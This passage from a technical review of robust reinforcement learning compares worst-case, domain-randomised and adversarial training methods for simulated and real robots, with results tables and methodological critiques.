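| Pendulum, swing-up | Ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Cheetah, run | Torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
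| Hopper, hop and stand | Calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | Three values from 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Walker, walk and run | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |

(For the pendulum, the paper's text gives the same numbers as arm lengths in metres.)

They trained an ordinary, a soft-robust and a worst-case agent on each task for 30,000 episodes and repeated everything five times. The worst-case agent earned more reward than the ordinary one under the test settings in all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one in every task except Cheetah, but did not outperform the worst-case agent.

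These tests are harder than the 2018 tests of robust options, where the training lengths covered the whole range of test lengths. Here, only three of the 27 test settings lie between training values. The Walker's thigh was at most 11% longer than nominal in training, but 56% to 78% longer in the tests.

On Cheetah, worst-case training helped even though the alternative training models all had longer torsos than the nominal one and the test models had shorter torsos. This is only one task, but it suggests that some of the caution learned in training carries over to changes outside the training models. A possible explanation comes from Walker, where the ordinary agent learned a regular gait and the worst-case agent learned to drag one leg, which may suit a wider range of bodies.

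Another experiment used a simulated robot hand with 20 motor commands, which had to turn a cube to a given orientation. The alternatives were smaller cubes. The worst-case agent again did better than the ordinary one, especially with the smallest cubes.

Another test on Cartpole balance and Pendulum started with the nominal model and changed it by increasing amounts. The soft-robust agent did best under small changes, but the worst-case agent overtook it under larger ones. Both were competitive with the ordinary agent in the nominal model.

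### What the follow-up checks rule out

Besides having a different objective, the worst-case agent sees three next states at each step, where the ordinary agent sees one, and the three come from versions of the system with different physics. The researchers tested which of these differences matters on Cartpole balance and Pendulum.

They first gave the ordinary agent three times as many episodes. It did no better, and sometimes did worse, which they attributed to overfitting to the nominal model. So the amount of data does not explain the worst-case agent's lead. To test whether the variety of data does, they trained an agent by domain randomisation on the same three settings. The worst-case agent did significantly better than this one too. Training on the other settings is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the comparison has a complication that I discuss below.

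Next, they changed the nominal model from the smallest training value to the middle or largest one. On Cartpole, all three agents then did about equally well. On Pendulum, where the middle value is still far from the test masses, the worst-case agent kept a large lead. Robust training can therefore help from more than one nominal model, but much of the Cartpole result depended on the distance between the nominal model and the tests. The researchers say they chose the smallest value to highlight robustness to large changes. An engineer who can move the nominal model closer to the real machine may not need robust training.

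In *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification*, Yu, Wang and Zhang (2021) compared their robust agent with ordinary agents trained with longer poles. These agents coped better with large changes than the original ordinary agent, but did not match the robust one. Training with a pole that was too long made the ordinary agent worse overall.

The last of these checks changed the values in the uncertainty set. On Pendulum, Mankowitz and colleagues replaced the third training value, 1.4, with 1.2, 1.3 or 2.0, and found that performance rose as this value approached the test range of 1.5 to 1.7. On Cartpole, they changed the third pole length to 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m and tested on lengths between 2.0 and 2.3 m. The robust agent was nearly optimal when the training length was close to the test lengths. It did worse at 3.5 m, though it still beat the ordinary agent. The protection therefore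 depends on which alternatives the set contains. General caution, which may have helped the Cheetah, explains at most part of the benefit, and the rest comes from a good guess about the test conditions.

The same change to the critic of a second algorithm, Stochastic Value Gradients, also produced large gains on both tasks, so the method does not depend on MPO.

### The same people chose the training and the tests

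A good guess at the training values matters a great deal, and the experimenters picked both the training values and the test values. They call this common practice and argue that practitioners often know enough about their machines to choose a sensible set. That may be true, but an experimenter who knows the test range has an advantage that practitioners in the factory do not have.

The Pendulum experiment shows how much freedom researchers have in choosing the training conditions. In the first version of their paper, from June 2019, Mankowitz and colleagues list training masses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The revised version lists 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and both versions test on the same masses, from 1.5 to 1.7. According to the paper's own check, the change should help the robust agents. There may have been a good reason for it. The worst-case agent beat the ordinary one in both versions, but the size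 of its advantage depends partly on which training masses the researchers chose.

Each task also varies only one parameter, whereas the factory's new arm might be longer, heavier and stiffer than the old one, with a slower motor. Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because three values for each of ten parameters make 59,049 settings, and the simulator would have to replay every step under all of them. Testing three values of a single parameter provides little evidence about whether a few well-chosen combinations would be enough.

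The tests run in the same simulator as the training, so if the simulator treats links as rigid, every "unseen" machine has rigid links too. These experiments can show that a policy tolerates wrong parameter values when the equations are right, but not that it tolerates wrong equations.

### Does worst-case training beat domain randomisation?

Mankowitz and colleagues also compared their worst-case agent, which used three settings of the pendulum, with a domain randomisation agent trained on a hundred. The extra settings helped domain randomisation, but it still did not outperform the worst-case agent.

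They explain the difference partly by how each method averages. Domain randomisation averages the squared errors from the different simulators, while the soft-robust agent averages the targets first and then takes one squared error. I don't think this explanation works. For $n$ targets $y_i$ with mean $\bar y$,

$$\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-Q)^2=(\bar y-Q)^2+\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2.$$

The last term does not depend on $Q$, because the algorithm holds the targets fixed during an update. Both methods therefore change the critic in the same way for the same state and action. They differ in where their data come from, because the randomised agent acts in all three simulators while the soft-robust agent acts only in the nominal one.

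In the first version of the paper, the soft-robust agent also significantly outperformed domain randomisation, even though it does not optimise for the worst case. So at least part of the gap between Robust MPO and domain randomisation must come from something other than the worst-case objective, such as the states that the agents visited.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) compares methods on 11 combinations of simulated robot and uncertainty set, each with two or three uncertain parameters. It reports both the worst and the average return over a grid of parameter settings. One of the methods, M2TD3, trains a policy against an adversary that picks the physical parameters. The scores for M2TD3 and domain randomisation come from a 2022 paper by Tanabe and colleagues. Returns are scaled so that an ordinary agent, trained with the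 TD3 algorithm, scores 0, and one unit is the size of the gap between that agent and M2TD3.

| | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.70 | 1.21 |

M2TD3 had the better worst case in nine of the 11 comparisons, and domain randomisation had the better average in eight. In three of them, M2TD3's average was lower than the ordinary agent's. As the theory predicts, each method mostly did better on the score it was designed for. Worst-case training beats domain randomisation at the edge of the range, but usually not across the range as a whole. Mankowitz and colleagues tested at or beyond the far end of the training range, so their results mostly measure performance at the edge.

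Domain randomisation achieved 70% of M2TD3's worst-case improvement without searching for bad cases. That may be enough for many purposes, especially as it needs no adversary and no replays.

### Between the average and the worst

In EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent runs whole episodes in simulators with randomly drawn parameters and learns only from the worst fraction of those episodes. If it keeps every episode, this is domain randomisation. The smaller the fraction, the closer the method comes to worst-case training. Each episode uses one model from start to finish, so EPOpt trains the agent for a fixed wrong model, whereas Robust MPO picks the worst next state at every step. An agent that keeps a tenth of its episodes must run ten times as many to learn from the same number.

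In experiments by Hiraoka and colleagues, EOOpt-0.1, a version of EPOpt for options, did worse than OC3 both in the worst tenth of runs and on average.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, replace the sharp cut-off with smooth weights. Their method, RAPO, trains with an ensemble of $K$ simulators and gives simulator $k$ a weight

$$w_k\propto\rho_k\,e^{-\beta J_k},$$

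where $\rho_k$ is its prior weight and $J_k$ the policy's return in it. A limit on the KL divergence between the new weights and the prior determines $\beta$. Suppose a policy earns 100, 80 and 20 in three equally likely simulators. With $\beta=0$, its score is the average, 67. With $\beta=0.02$, the weights are 13%, 20% and 67%, and the score is 43. As $\beta$ grows, the score approaches 20.

RAPO treats next states in a similar way. In place of a minimum, the critic's target uses the worst expectation in a KL ball of radius $\epsilon$,

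$$\max_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V(s')}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\Big\},$$

where $\hat p$ is the nominal distribution of next states. Here $\eta$ controls how strongly the adversary favours bad outcomes. Solving for $\eta$ at every step would be slow, so a second network learns to predict it.

Kim and Sreenath object to taking a hard minimum over sampled next states. With $m$ equally likely samples, the minimum puts all the weight on one sample, and the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of $\log m$ from the nominal one. For three samples the divergence is about 1.1, so a KL ball with a smaller radius excludes that distribution. The objection is right for KL balls but does not apply to Robust MPO, whose uncertainty set contains each of its three simulators.

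Kim and Sreenath also argue that a finite list of simulators leaves some dynamics uncovered, and that their guarantee extends beyond the simulators in the ensemble. I think this claims too much for deterministic simulators, because their KL ball, like any other, can reweight the ensemble's next states but cannot add a new one. The policy may still cope with a new arm. In their experiments, they report that RAPO outperforms earlier robust methods and generalises better to dynamics outside the training range, though the theorem does not explain this result.

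### Limits on cost as well as return

A changed machine can break safety rules as well as earn less. Mankowitz and colleagues extended the worst-case update to such rules in 2020. Their agent maximises its worst-case return subject to a limit $\beta$ on its worst-case cost:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tr_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P'\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E^{\pi,P'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tc_t\Big]\le\beta,$$

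where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, for example for moving a joint too fast. It learns two critics, one for return and one for cost, and a multiplier that makes cost count for more whenever the worst-case estimate exceeds the limit.

The two worst cases can come from different models. A heavy pole might make the task take longest, while a light one makes the cart move too fast. The agent then has to plan for both at once, even though no real pole is both heavy and light.

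The experiments covered six tasks with three training settings and nine or ten test settings each, and every agent was trained five times. To separate the effects of making the return robust and making the cost robust, the experiments compared agents with each alone, both or neither. The table shows results averaged over all test settings for two underlying algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The maximum return was 1,000, and the overshoot is how far an agent's average cost exceeded the limit.

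| Worst case applied to | Return (D4PG) | Overshoot (D4PG) | Return (DMPO) | Overshoot (DMPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making the return robust barely improved safety. An engineer who wants the new arm to respect a speed limit has to include that limit in the worst-case calculation, because a policy that still does its job may exceed it.

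Even the best agents broke the safety limits under changed physics. The published task descriptions set these limits at about 0.1, so an average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit. The gains in return are less certain than the gains in safety. With D4PG, the returns of 734 and 673 differ by 61, which is less than the standard deviation of either (78 and 93, respectively).

On a walker with altered thighs, the robust agents kept their costs far below the limit, which the researchers took as a sign that they could also be too cautious.

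### A series of ordinary problems

Worst-case training is awkward because the policy and the worst model keep changing together. Zouitine and colleagues separate the two. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary agent on one model.
2. Search the uncertainty set for the model in which the current policy does worst.
3. Train a new ordinary agent on that model and add it to the collection.
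4. Value each action by the lowest estimate of any agent in the collection, and go back to step 2 unless the search finds nothing worse.

The method assumes that the best guaranteed return, $\max_\pi\min_P R(\pi,P)$, equals the lowest of the models' best returns, $\min_P\max_\pi R(\pi,P)$. This holds for memoryless policies under conditions such as rectangularity and convexity, but can fail without them. In the three-state example with $p$ equal to 0 or 1, each model allows a return of 4.74, but no memoryless policy guarantees more than 2.37 across both. The simulated robots' model sets are not rectangular either, as the researchers note, so the method is a heuristic for them.

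On the scale of the earlier table, IWOCS has an average worst-case score of 1.88 and an average score of 3.01, both well above those of M2TD3 and domain randomisation. It used the same total number of simulated steps as those methods, four or five million, divided among its agents.

The two Hopper sets, with scores of 6.34 and 4.64, raise the IWOCS average to 1.88. The average over the other nine sets is 1.08, about the same as M2TD3. On the four-legged Ant, IWOCS scored only $-0.27$ and 0.43. The researchers suspect that extreme settings with almost no mass or friction made the Ant's movements too chaotic to learn from. IWOCS also builds on a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, which has an entropy bonus and some robustness of its own, while M2TD3 and the domain-randomised agent build on TD3. A soft actor-critic agent with domain randomisation would have shown how much of the gain comes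 from the choice of algorithm.

IWOCS may also score highly because its policy identifies the dynamics as it goes, which a memoryless policy cannot do. IWOCS must not rely on an agent in states that agent never visited, so it learns a predictor of the next state for each model in its collection. If the last observed step does not match a model's prediction, IWOCS ignores the agent for that model, and if no model matches, it falls back on a policy trained by domain randomisation. The paper presents this as a test of whether a state is familiar, but a mismatch can also mean that the machine has different physics.

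Yu and colleagues use memory explicitly for this purpose. They argue that a worst-case policy performs worse than it needs to, since an agent can infer the current physics from its recent history. Their agent feeds its last ten steps to a recurrent network, while an adversary changes one parameter by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, at most about once every 40 steps. The agent did best on three of four tasks. On the fourth, a walker, it got worse as the torso became heavier, and a memoryless agent trained against the same adversary did best.

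They also found that random parameter changes improved robustness less than adversarial ones. This may not be further evidence for worst-case training, because their adversary is not designed to lower the return. It mainly picks the parameter that would change the next observation most, so the result may only show that training on large changes improves robustness more than training on small ones.

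### Doing without the replays

A factory may have logs from each of its robots but no simulator that can reproduce them all. Mankowitz and colleagues tested a method for this case on Cartpole and Pendulum. They generated separate data for each training setting, fitted a transition model to each dataset, and used the fitted models as the uncertainty set. The agent still trained in one nominal simulator.

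With batches of only a few hundred transitions, the fitted models were too inaccurate and the policies were poor. With very large batches, up to a million, the results matched those from the true simulators. With intermediate batches, the fitted models gave better results than the true simulators, especially under large changes. The researchers suggest that small model errors act as extra perturbations around each next state, which usefully makes the set slightly larger. That is plausible, but they found the best batch size by looking at the test results, and a factory would not know in advance how much model error to aim for.

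Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, make such perturbations on purpose and need only the nominal simulator. After each step, their algorithm searches a small box around the next state for the point with the lowest value,

$$\min_{\|\hat s-s'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}V(\hat s),$$

and learns from that point instead. To a first approximation, the value falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the critic's slopes, so a critic that is steep by mistake creates dangers that don't exist. They therefore add a penalty on the slopes, known as Lipschitz regularisation.

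They trained agents four times on each of Cartpole and Ant and varied mass and friction together, from 0.2 to 1.8 times their nominal values, in a grid of 121 environments. The table compares PPO, a standard algorithm, with the two additions at $\epsilon=0.003$. "Edge" is the lowest average return among the environments on the grid's border.

| | Cartpole, nominal | Cartpole, edge | Ant, nominal | Ant, edge |
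|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 498 | 223 | 6,340 | 4,005 |
| With search | 498 | 333 | 5,998 | 3,764 |
| With search and smooth critic | 498 | 357 | 6,985 | 4,223 |

On Cartpole, all three agents performed equally well in the nominal model, so the gain at the edge is a gain in robustness, and most of it came from the search. On the Ant, the search alone lowered the return everywhere, but adding the smooth critic more than made up for the loss. The final agent had a higher nominal return than plain PPO but kept slightly less of it at the edge, 60% compared with 63%. The comparison did not include an agent with a smooth critic and no search, which might have done just as well on the Ant.

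The radius is hard to choose. As $\epsilon$ rises from 0.001 to 0.01 over five values, the full method's scores at the edge of the Cartpole grid are 215, 357, 143, 314 and 250. Much of this variation may be chance, since each value had only four training runs. On the Ant, too large a radius clearly lowers the return. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the return in the unchanged simulator was 181 with the search alone and 3,076 with the smooth critic added, which is still less than half of plain PPO's return.

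## Comparative tests: does robustness to one disturbance carry over to another?

In theory, a wrong transition model, random noise and an attack call for different objectives. But a trained neural network solves none of these problems exactly, and a policy that has learned to withstand pushes might also cope with a heavier arm. Training an agent against one disturbance and testing it against another is the direct way to find out.

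### Training against an opponent's forces

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, expected robustness to one disturbance to carry over to another. They argue that nobody can list every way reality might differ from a simulator, but that these differences act on a machine like extra forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction acts like a force that opposes the motion at each point of contact.

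For a wrong mass, the argument takes one line of algebra. Suppose a block has mass $m$ in the model and $m+\Delta$ in reality. A push $u$ gives the real block an acceleration $a$ with $(m+\Delta)a=u$, so

$$ma=u-\Delta a.$$

The real block therefore moves as the model's block would if an extra force $-\Delta a$ acted on it. If the real block is half a kilogram heavier and accelerates at 2 m/s², that force is 1 N. An agent that can withstand any force of up to 1 N can handle this error. But the force from a wrong mass disappears when the block stops accelerating, whereas an opponent can push at any time.

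In their method, RARL, one network controls the robot while another, the adversary, pushes on chosen parts of it, such as a hopper's foot. The adversary earns whatever the robot loses. The researchers train one network while holding the other fixed, then swap. They trained 50 policies this way on each of five simulated tasks, and compared them with policies from the same algorithm without an adversary. With no disturbance in the test, the best policies had these average returns:

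| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,000 | 5,093 | 358 | 3,614 | 5,418 |
| RARL | 1,000 | 5,444 | 354 | 3,590 | 5,854 |

Pinto and colleagues then changed the mass of the pendulum or the robot's torso without training the policies further. They left out Swimmer, which such changes hardly affect. In their graphs, the RARL policies perform significantly better with the new masses. When they changed the friction under the three robots with legs, the ordinary policies lost much of their return and the RARL policies lost less. The RARL policies also had higher returns under most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

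None of these agents had trained with a different mass or friction, so some robustness did carry over. But with the original physics, RARL's best policies already scored 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2D, and its average over the 50 runs was higher on every task except the pendulum. Part of its lead under changed physics may therefore come from having learned the task better. No agent trained with random pushes, so the experiment also cannot show whether the pushes had to come from an opponent.

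### Training against altered actions

Tessler and colleagues gave their adversary less freedom. It could interfere only through the robot's own motors, either by occasionally taking over from the agent or by constantly blending its actions with the agent's, at a strength of $\alpha=0.1$ in both cases. They tested the agents without the adversary, at masses not used in training, and also with random actions replacing some of the agent's. Each result covers five training runs, with 100 test episodes each.

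In most of the simulated tasks, both versions coped with new masses better than an ordinary agent trained with the DDPG algorithm. Which version did better varied between tasks. On Hopper, it was the agent trained with takeovers, even though blending was supposed to be the closer match to a wrong mass.

The Hopper result is also the least reliable, because the researchers tuned their settings on it. For each version, they considered 60 combinations of five adversary strengths, four training schedules and three ways of exploring, and judged them by performance at the unfamiliar masses. They used the chosen settings on the other tasks without retuning, so those results are better evidence.

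Both versions usually beat the ordinary agent even without any disturbance. Tessler and colleagues suggest that their training acts as a regulariser, discouraging policies that fit the training conditions too closely. They also found that an agent facing takeovers did better than the ordinary agent without the random exploration that DDPG normally needs, so the adversary's interference may help the agent to explore. When they used the adversary only in the learning update, the blended version kept most of its gain, but the takeover version also needed the interference during data collection. Both explanations could hold even if altered actions do not resemble a wrong mass.

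On the inverted pendulum, the agent trained with takeovers did worse than the agent trained without them. The researchers suggest that the settings tuned on Hopper did not suit this task, or that an adversary with so much control made balancing impossible to learn.

### Repeating the test with other agents

Later work found weaknesses in training with a single adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) reports that agents overfit to the one opponent they face and become more robust when they train against many. *Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which training against the latest and hardest adversary hindered the agent. Its own agents, trained with regularisation, transferred to a wider range of unseen tasks than RARL's.

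Lee and Lee (2026) ran the most direct cross-test in *Taming the Adversary*. They trained each method 20 times to balance a pole on a cart, then tested every policy under a constant sideways force and, separately, with 15 combinations of pole and cart mass. The table gives the average cost, so lower is better. CoDRA is their method. Its adversary gains from pushing harder only if the agent's cost grows proportionally faster than the square of the force.

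| Training disturbance | Nothing changed | Constant force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DDPG) | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Adversary's forces (RARL) | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Adversary's forces (CoDRA) | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Action takeovers | 4.24 | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Blended actions | 8.17 | 34.7 | 28.7 |

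Here RARL was no better than ordinary training at handling a wrong mass. Both kinds of altered action made the agent much worse at the unchanged task, consistent with the failure Tessler and colleagues reported. Training with random masses protected best against wrong masses and worst against a constant force.

The algebra above suggests a reason. A pole of any mass can stand upright at rest, so an agent trained only on different masses could always aim for upright. Under a constant sideways force, the pole has to lean into the force to stay balanced, and the agent does not learn to do that by training on random masses.

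The pattern reversed on a double pendulum. CoDRA's agents had trained only against forces, but they had the lowest cost in eight of nine mass combinations, beating even agents trained on random masses from the same range. Agents trained with random pushes also beat the mass-trained agents in most combinations. In the ninth combination, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for training with takeovers.

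Before any change, though, CoDRA's cost on the double pendulum was 0.08, about a thirteenth of the mass-trained agents' cost. The force-trained agents were therefore already much better at balancing, which probably explains much of their lead. The two pendulums show that a transfer result on one machine may not hold even on a very similar one.

### Observations, actions and dynamics one at a time

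Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and SAC, with RARL and with RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries that alter actions. After training the agents to balance a pole on a cart, they disturbed the observations, the actions or the "dynamics". In their main tests, disturbing the dynamics meant applying an external force to the pole, not changing its length or mass. Each disturbance was white noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse or one of two repeating waves.

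All four agents withstood action disturbances better than any other kind. PPO kept almost its full return under a lasting action disturbance of up to 5 N. Overall, the methods designed for robustness did about as well as the ordinary ones, and which agent did best depended on the disturbance. RAP did best under white noise in the actions, and PPO under heavy white noise in the observations. RARL was slightly ahead when a lasting force acted on the pole, but PPO was ahead when the force was brief. A brief error in the observations hardly affected any agent, while a repeating one quickly reduced every agent's return to almost nothing.

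The finding that agents cope best with action disturbances depends partly on the units. An action disturbance pushes the cart, and a "dynamics" disturbance pushes the pole. For a uniform pole of mass $m$ on a cart of mass $M$, a force at the top of the pole initially tilts it $(2M+m)/m$ times as fast as an equal force on the cart. With the default masses of 0.1 and 1 kg, that is 21 times as fast. (The paper also describes the force as acting at the pole's centre of mass, which would make the factor 10.) The agent can also cancel a push on the cart directly with its motor, but it has no motor on the pole. There is also no common scale for comparing a force of 5 N with an error of 0.1 radians in an observed angle.

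Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO and RAP with white noise at various levels. The agents trained without noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Adding noise to the observations during training was especially harmful and reduced the return to nearly zero. Longer training did not help. So training with a disturbance does not guarantee robustness even to that disturbance.

Their supplementary experiments do change the transition model, by multiplying the pole's length and both masses by 1.5. The table shows the error in holding the target position, and lower is again better. PPO's errors are shown as ranges because the researchers measured it in several comparisons.

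| Training | Nothing changed | Parameters × 1.5 | Random force on pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 0.18–0.22 | 17.3–17.7 | 20.1–20.6 |
| Widely varied lengths and masses | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Adversary's forces (RARL) | 2.98 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Adversary's altered actions (RAP) | 0.21 | 16.9 | 19.6 |
| Risk aversion (CVaR of the worst tenth) | 0.59 | 5.7 | 8.3 |

In Glossop and colleagues' tests, domain randomisation over lengths and masses carried over very well to forces, the opposite of what Lee and Lee found on their single pendulum. But Glossop and colleagues also varied the pole's length, and they applied a random force instead of a constant one, so the agent did not have to hold a steady lean. RARL's training against forces carried over to changed parameters, but its error was much larger when nothing had changed. RAP's training against altered actions barely helped with forces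 or changed parameters.

The last row is harder to interpret. The risk-averse agent uses SAC as its base, not PPO, and its error under changed parameters was still only 6.9 at a setting that the researchers equate with maximising the plain average. Much of the gain may therefore come from the base algorithm. (Their printed formula would leave some risk aversion even at that setting.)

On a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path, domain randomisation mostly lost its advantage because the agent never learned the basic task well. The broad protection it gave on the cart-pole may therefore not carry over to harder systems. On the same quadrotor task, RARL and RAP each outperformed PPO on the disturbance they had trained against.

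### Larger benchmarks

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of more than sixty tasks in which a researcher can disturb what the agent sees, what it does or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random or adversarial, can change the robot's body or its surroundings, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

Their experiments tested different algorithms on different disturbances, so they do not rank the algorithms across all of them. PPO and SAC were tested on HalfCheetah with noise in observations and actions, and did worse as the noise grew. OMPO was tested on a four-legged robot with changing gravity and wind and on a hopper with changing limb lengths, and lost much of its return on both. Three other methods were tested on opening doors or lifting objects when properties such as position and colour changed together. The best of these,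 RSC, was designed for misleading correlations of this kind. It outperformed ATLA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies observations. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because the comparison did not include a test with falsified observations, where ATLA might have done better.

In one of their experiments, they let a language model choose the errors in a PPO agent's observations and compared this with uniform random noise over the same range. The chosen errors reduced the return more, so an agent's robustness to random errors of a given size is a poor guide to its robustness to deliberate ones.

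*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader comparison, covering 17 robust algorithms and 273 disturbance settings. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, though both got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

These results fit better with training that has side effects, such as more exploration or smoother policies, which help in some tests and not in others. Methods trained against a particular disturbance did not consistently do best under it, as they would have if each kind of training protected only against its own disturbance. Chen and colleagues also found that the gains varied with both the task and the disturbance, whereas a single general robustness would give a method a similar advantage across disturbances.

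Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, using published benchmarks and their own small grid worlds. The ranking of three standard algorithms depended on which part of the task they altered, and no algorithm was best in every case. They conclude that a claim of robustness should name the changes tested.

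An agent that is robust to one kind of wrong transition model may not be robust to another. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents an agent that learns from recorded data, some of it from a machine with different dynamics. The agent's performance held up consistently when an adversary moved each next state to the worst point nearby, but fell by 42.1% under even mild changes to the robot's body shape. The researchers attribute this drop to the lack of such changes in the data. In the factory, a policy could therefore pass a test with adversarial changes to the dynamics and still fail with a longer arm.

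### Disturbances of unequal size

Most of these comparisons are unfair because the disturbances differ in size. Lee and Lee's random training masses covered the whole range of test masses, but on the single pendulum their strongest test force was more than twice the adversary's limit of 2.5. An agent that did well on masses and badly on forces may have faced an easier test on masses.

The strength of the adversary used in training raises the same problem. In the cart-pole experiments by Glossop and colleagues, RARL's error under changed parameters was about 18 with either of the two weaker adversaries, no better than PPO's. The table above shows the best of the four strengths they tried. A researcher who tested only weak adversaries would have concluded that robustness to forces does not carry over to changed parameters. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified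 Environments* (2022) makes a related criticism of earlier adversarial methods, which assume that the designer has already chosen a suitable range of disturbances.

The percentage change in a parameter is not a good common scale either. PPO's error was 17.3 when the researchers multiplied the cart-pole's parameters by 1.5, but only 6.9 when they multiplied by 8.

A fairer approach is to match disturbances by the harm they do to an ordinary agent. In one of the cart-pole comparisons, PPO's error rose from about 0.2 to 20.1 under a random force of up to 1 N, and to 17.6 under the changed parameters, so the two were roughly equally harmful. RARL reduced these errors by 60% and 67%. By this measure, its training against forces helped just as much with a wrong model as with forces. Action noise with a standard deviation of 1 N did PPO no harm, so RAP's failure to beat PPO in that test is not evidence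 that action-robust training is useless.

Matching the scales of two disturbances does not always make robustness to one carry over to the other. On Lee and Lee's single pendulum, training the ordinary agent with random masses cut its worst-case cost across masses by 39% but raised its cost under the constant force by 86%, an increase that no choice of scale would turn into a benefit.

These tests also don't compare a wrong model that stays fixed with one that changes at every step, the distinction that mattered most in theory. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, would allow a clean comparison because gravity and friction can change either once per episode or at every step. A researcher could train agents with and without memory under both schedules, using the same range of friction, and see whether memory helps more when friction stays fixed within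 an episode.

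## Evidence from physical machines

In a simulation test, the experimenter chooses what is wrong with the model, such as a pole that is too long or friction that is too high, and everything else is exact. In a test on a real machine, the experimenter still chooses the machine and the task, but cannot choose the errors to suit the method. The machine's joints stick, its motors respond late and weaken with wear, its feet sink into ground that the simulator treats as hard, and its sensors are noisy, all at the same time. There may be no simulator setting that reproduces some of these errors.

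Engineers have three main ways to prepare for a machine whose dynamics differ from the simulator's. They can train one fixed policy that tolerates many models, train a policy that infers the current dynamics and adapts to them, or use real data to correct the simulator. He and Xu review all three in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) and note that engineers often combine them, so only matched comparisons can show what each contributes.

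### An arm that pushes a puck

In an early study, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) compared several policies trained to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target, all on the same seven-jointed Fetch arm. They randomised 95 quantities in the simulator, including link masses, joint damping, puck friction and table height, and barely calibrated it to the real arm. Given the same commands, the real and simulated joints followed clearly different paths.

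| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomised, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomised, sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

Randomisation helped, since the policy trained without it never succeeded on the real arm. The memoryless policy in the second row responds the same way to all the models, and it succeeded two times out of three.

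The evidence that memory helped is weaker. In theory it should help, because an agent with memory can learn an error that stays fixed, as in the three-state example. The arm's masses and friction stayed fixed during an episode, and the recurrent policy had the highest success rate. But its lead of 22 percentage points over the memoryless policy is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper's margins of error also leave out differences between training runs, since they match what chance variation between trials would produce alone.

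Peng and colleagues then attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed its contact with the table. The recurrent policy succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as before. They report this test only for the recurrent policy, so it doesn't show how the others would have performed.

They also trained recurrent policies with one kind of randomisation switched off:

| Left out of training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
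|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Variation in link mass | 64% | 22 |
| Variation in puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Variation in the time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

Leaving sensor noise out of training did at least as much damage as leaving out any of the physical variations. Without it, the arm failed three times out of four, and a researcher who saw this might well have blamed the dynamics. The time between actions combines noise with a wrong transition model. In training it changed at random at every step, around an average that was fixed for each episode at between 41 and 48 ms. The experiment cannot show whether the policy needed practice with the random variation or with the unknown average.

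### Robots that infer the dynamics as they walk

A walking robot has little time to learn, because a few bad steps can break it. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, moved the learning into the simulator. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and its training has two phases:

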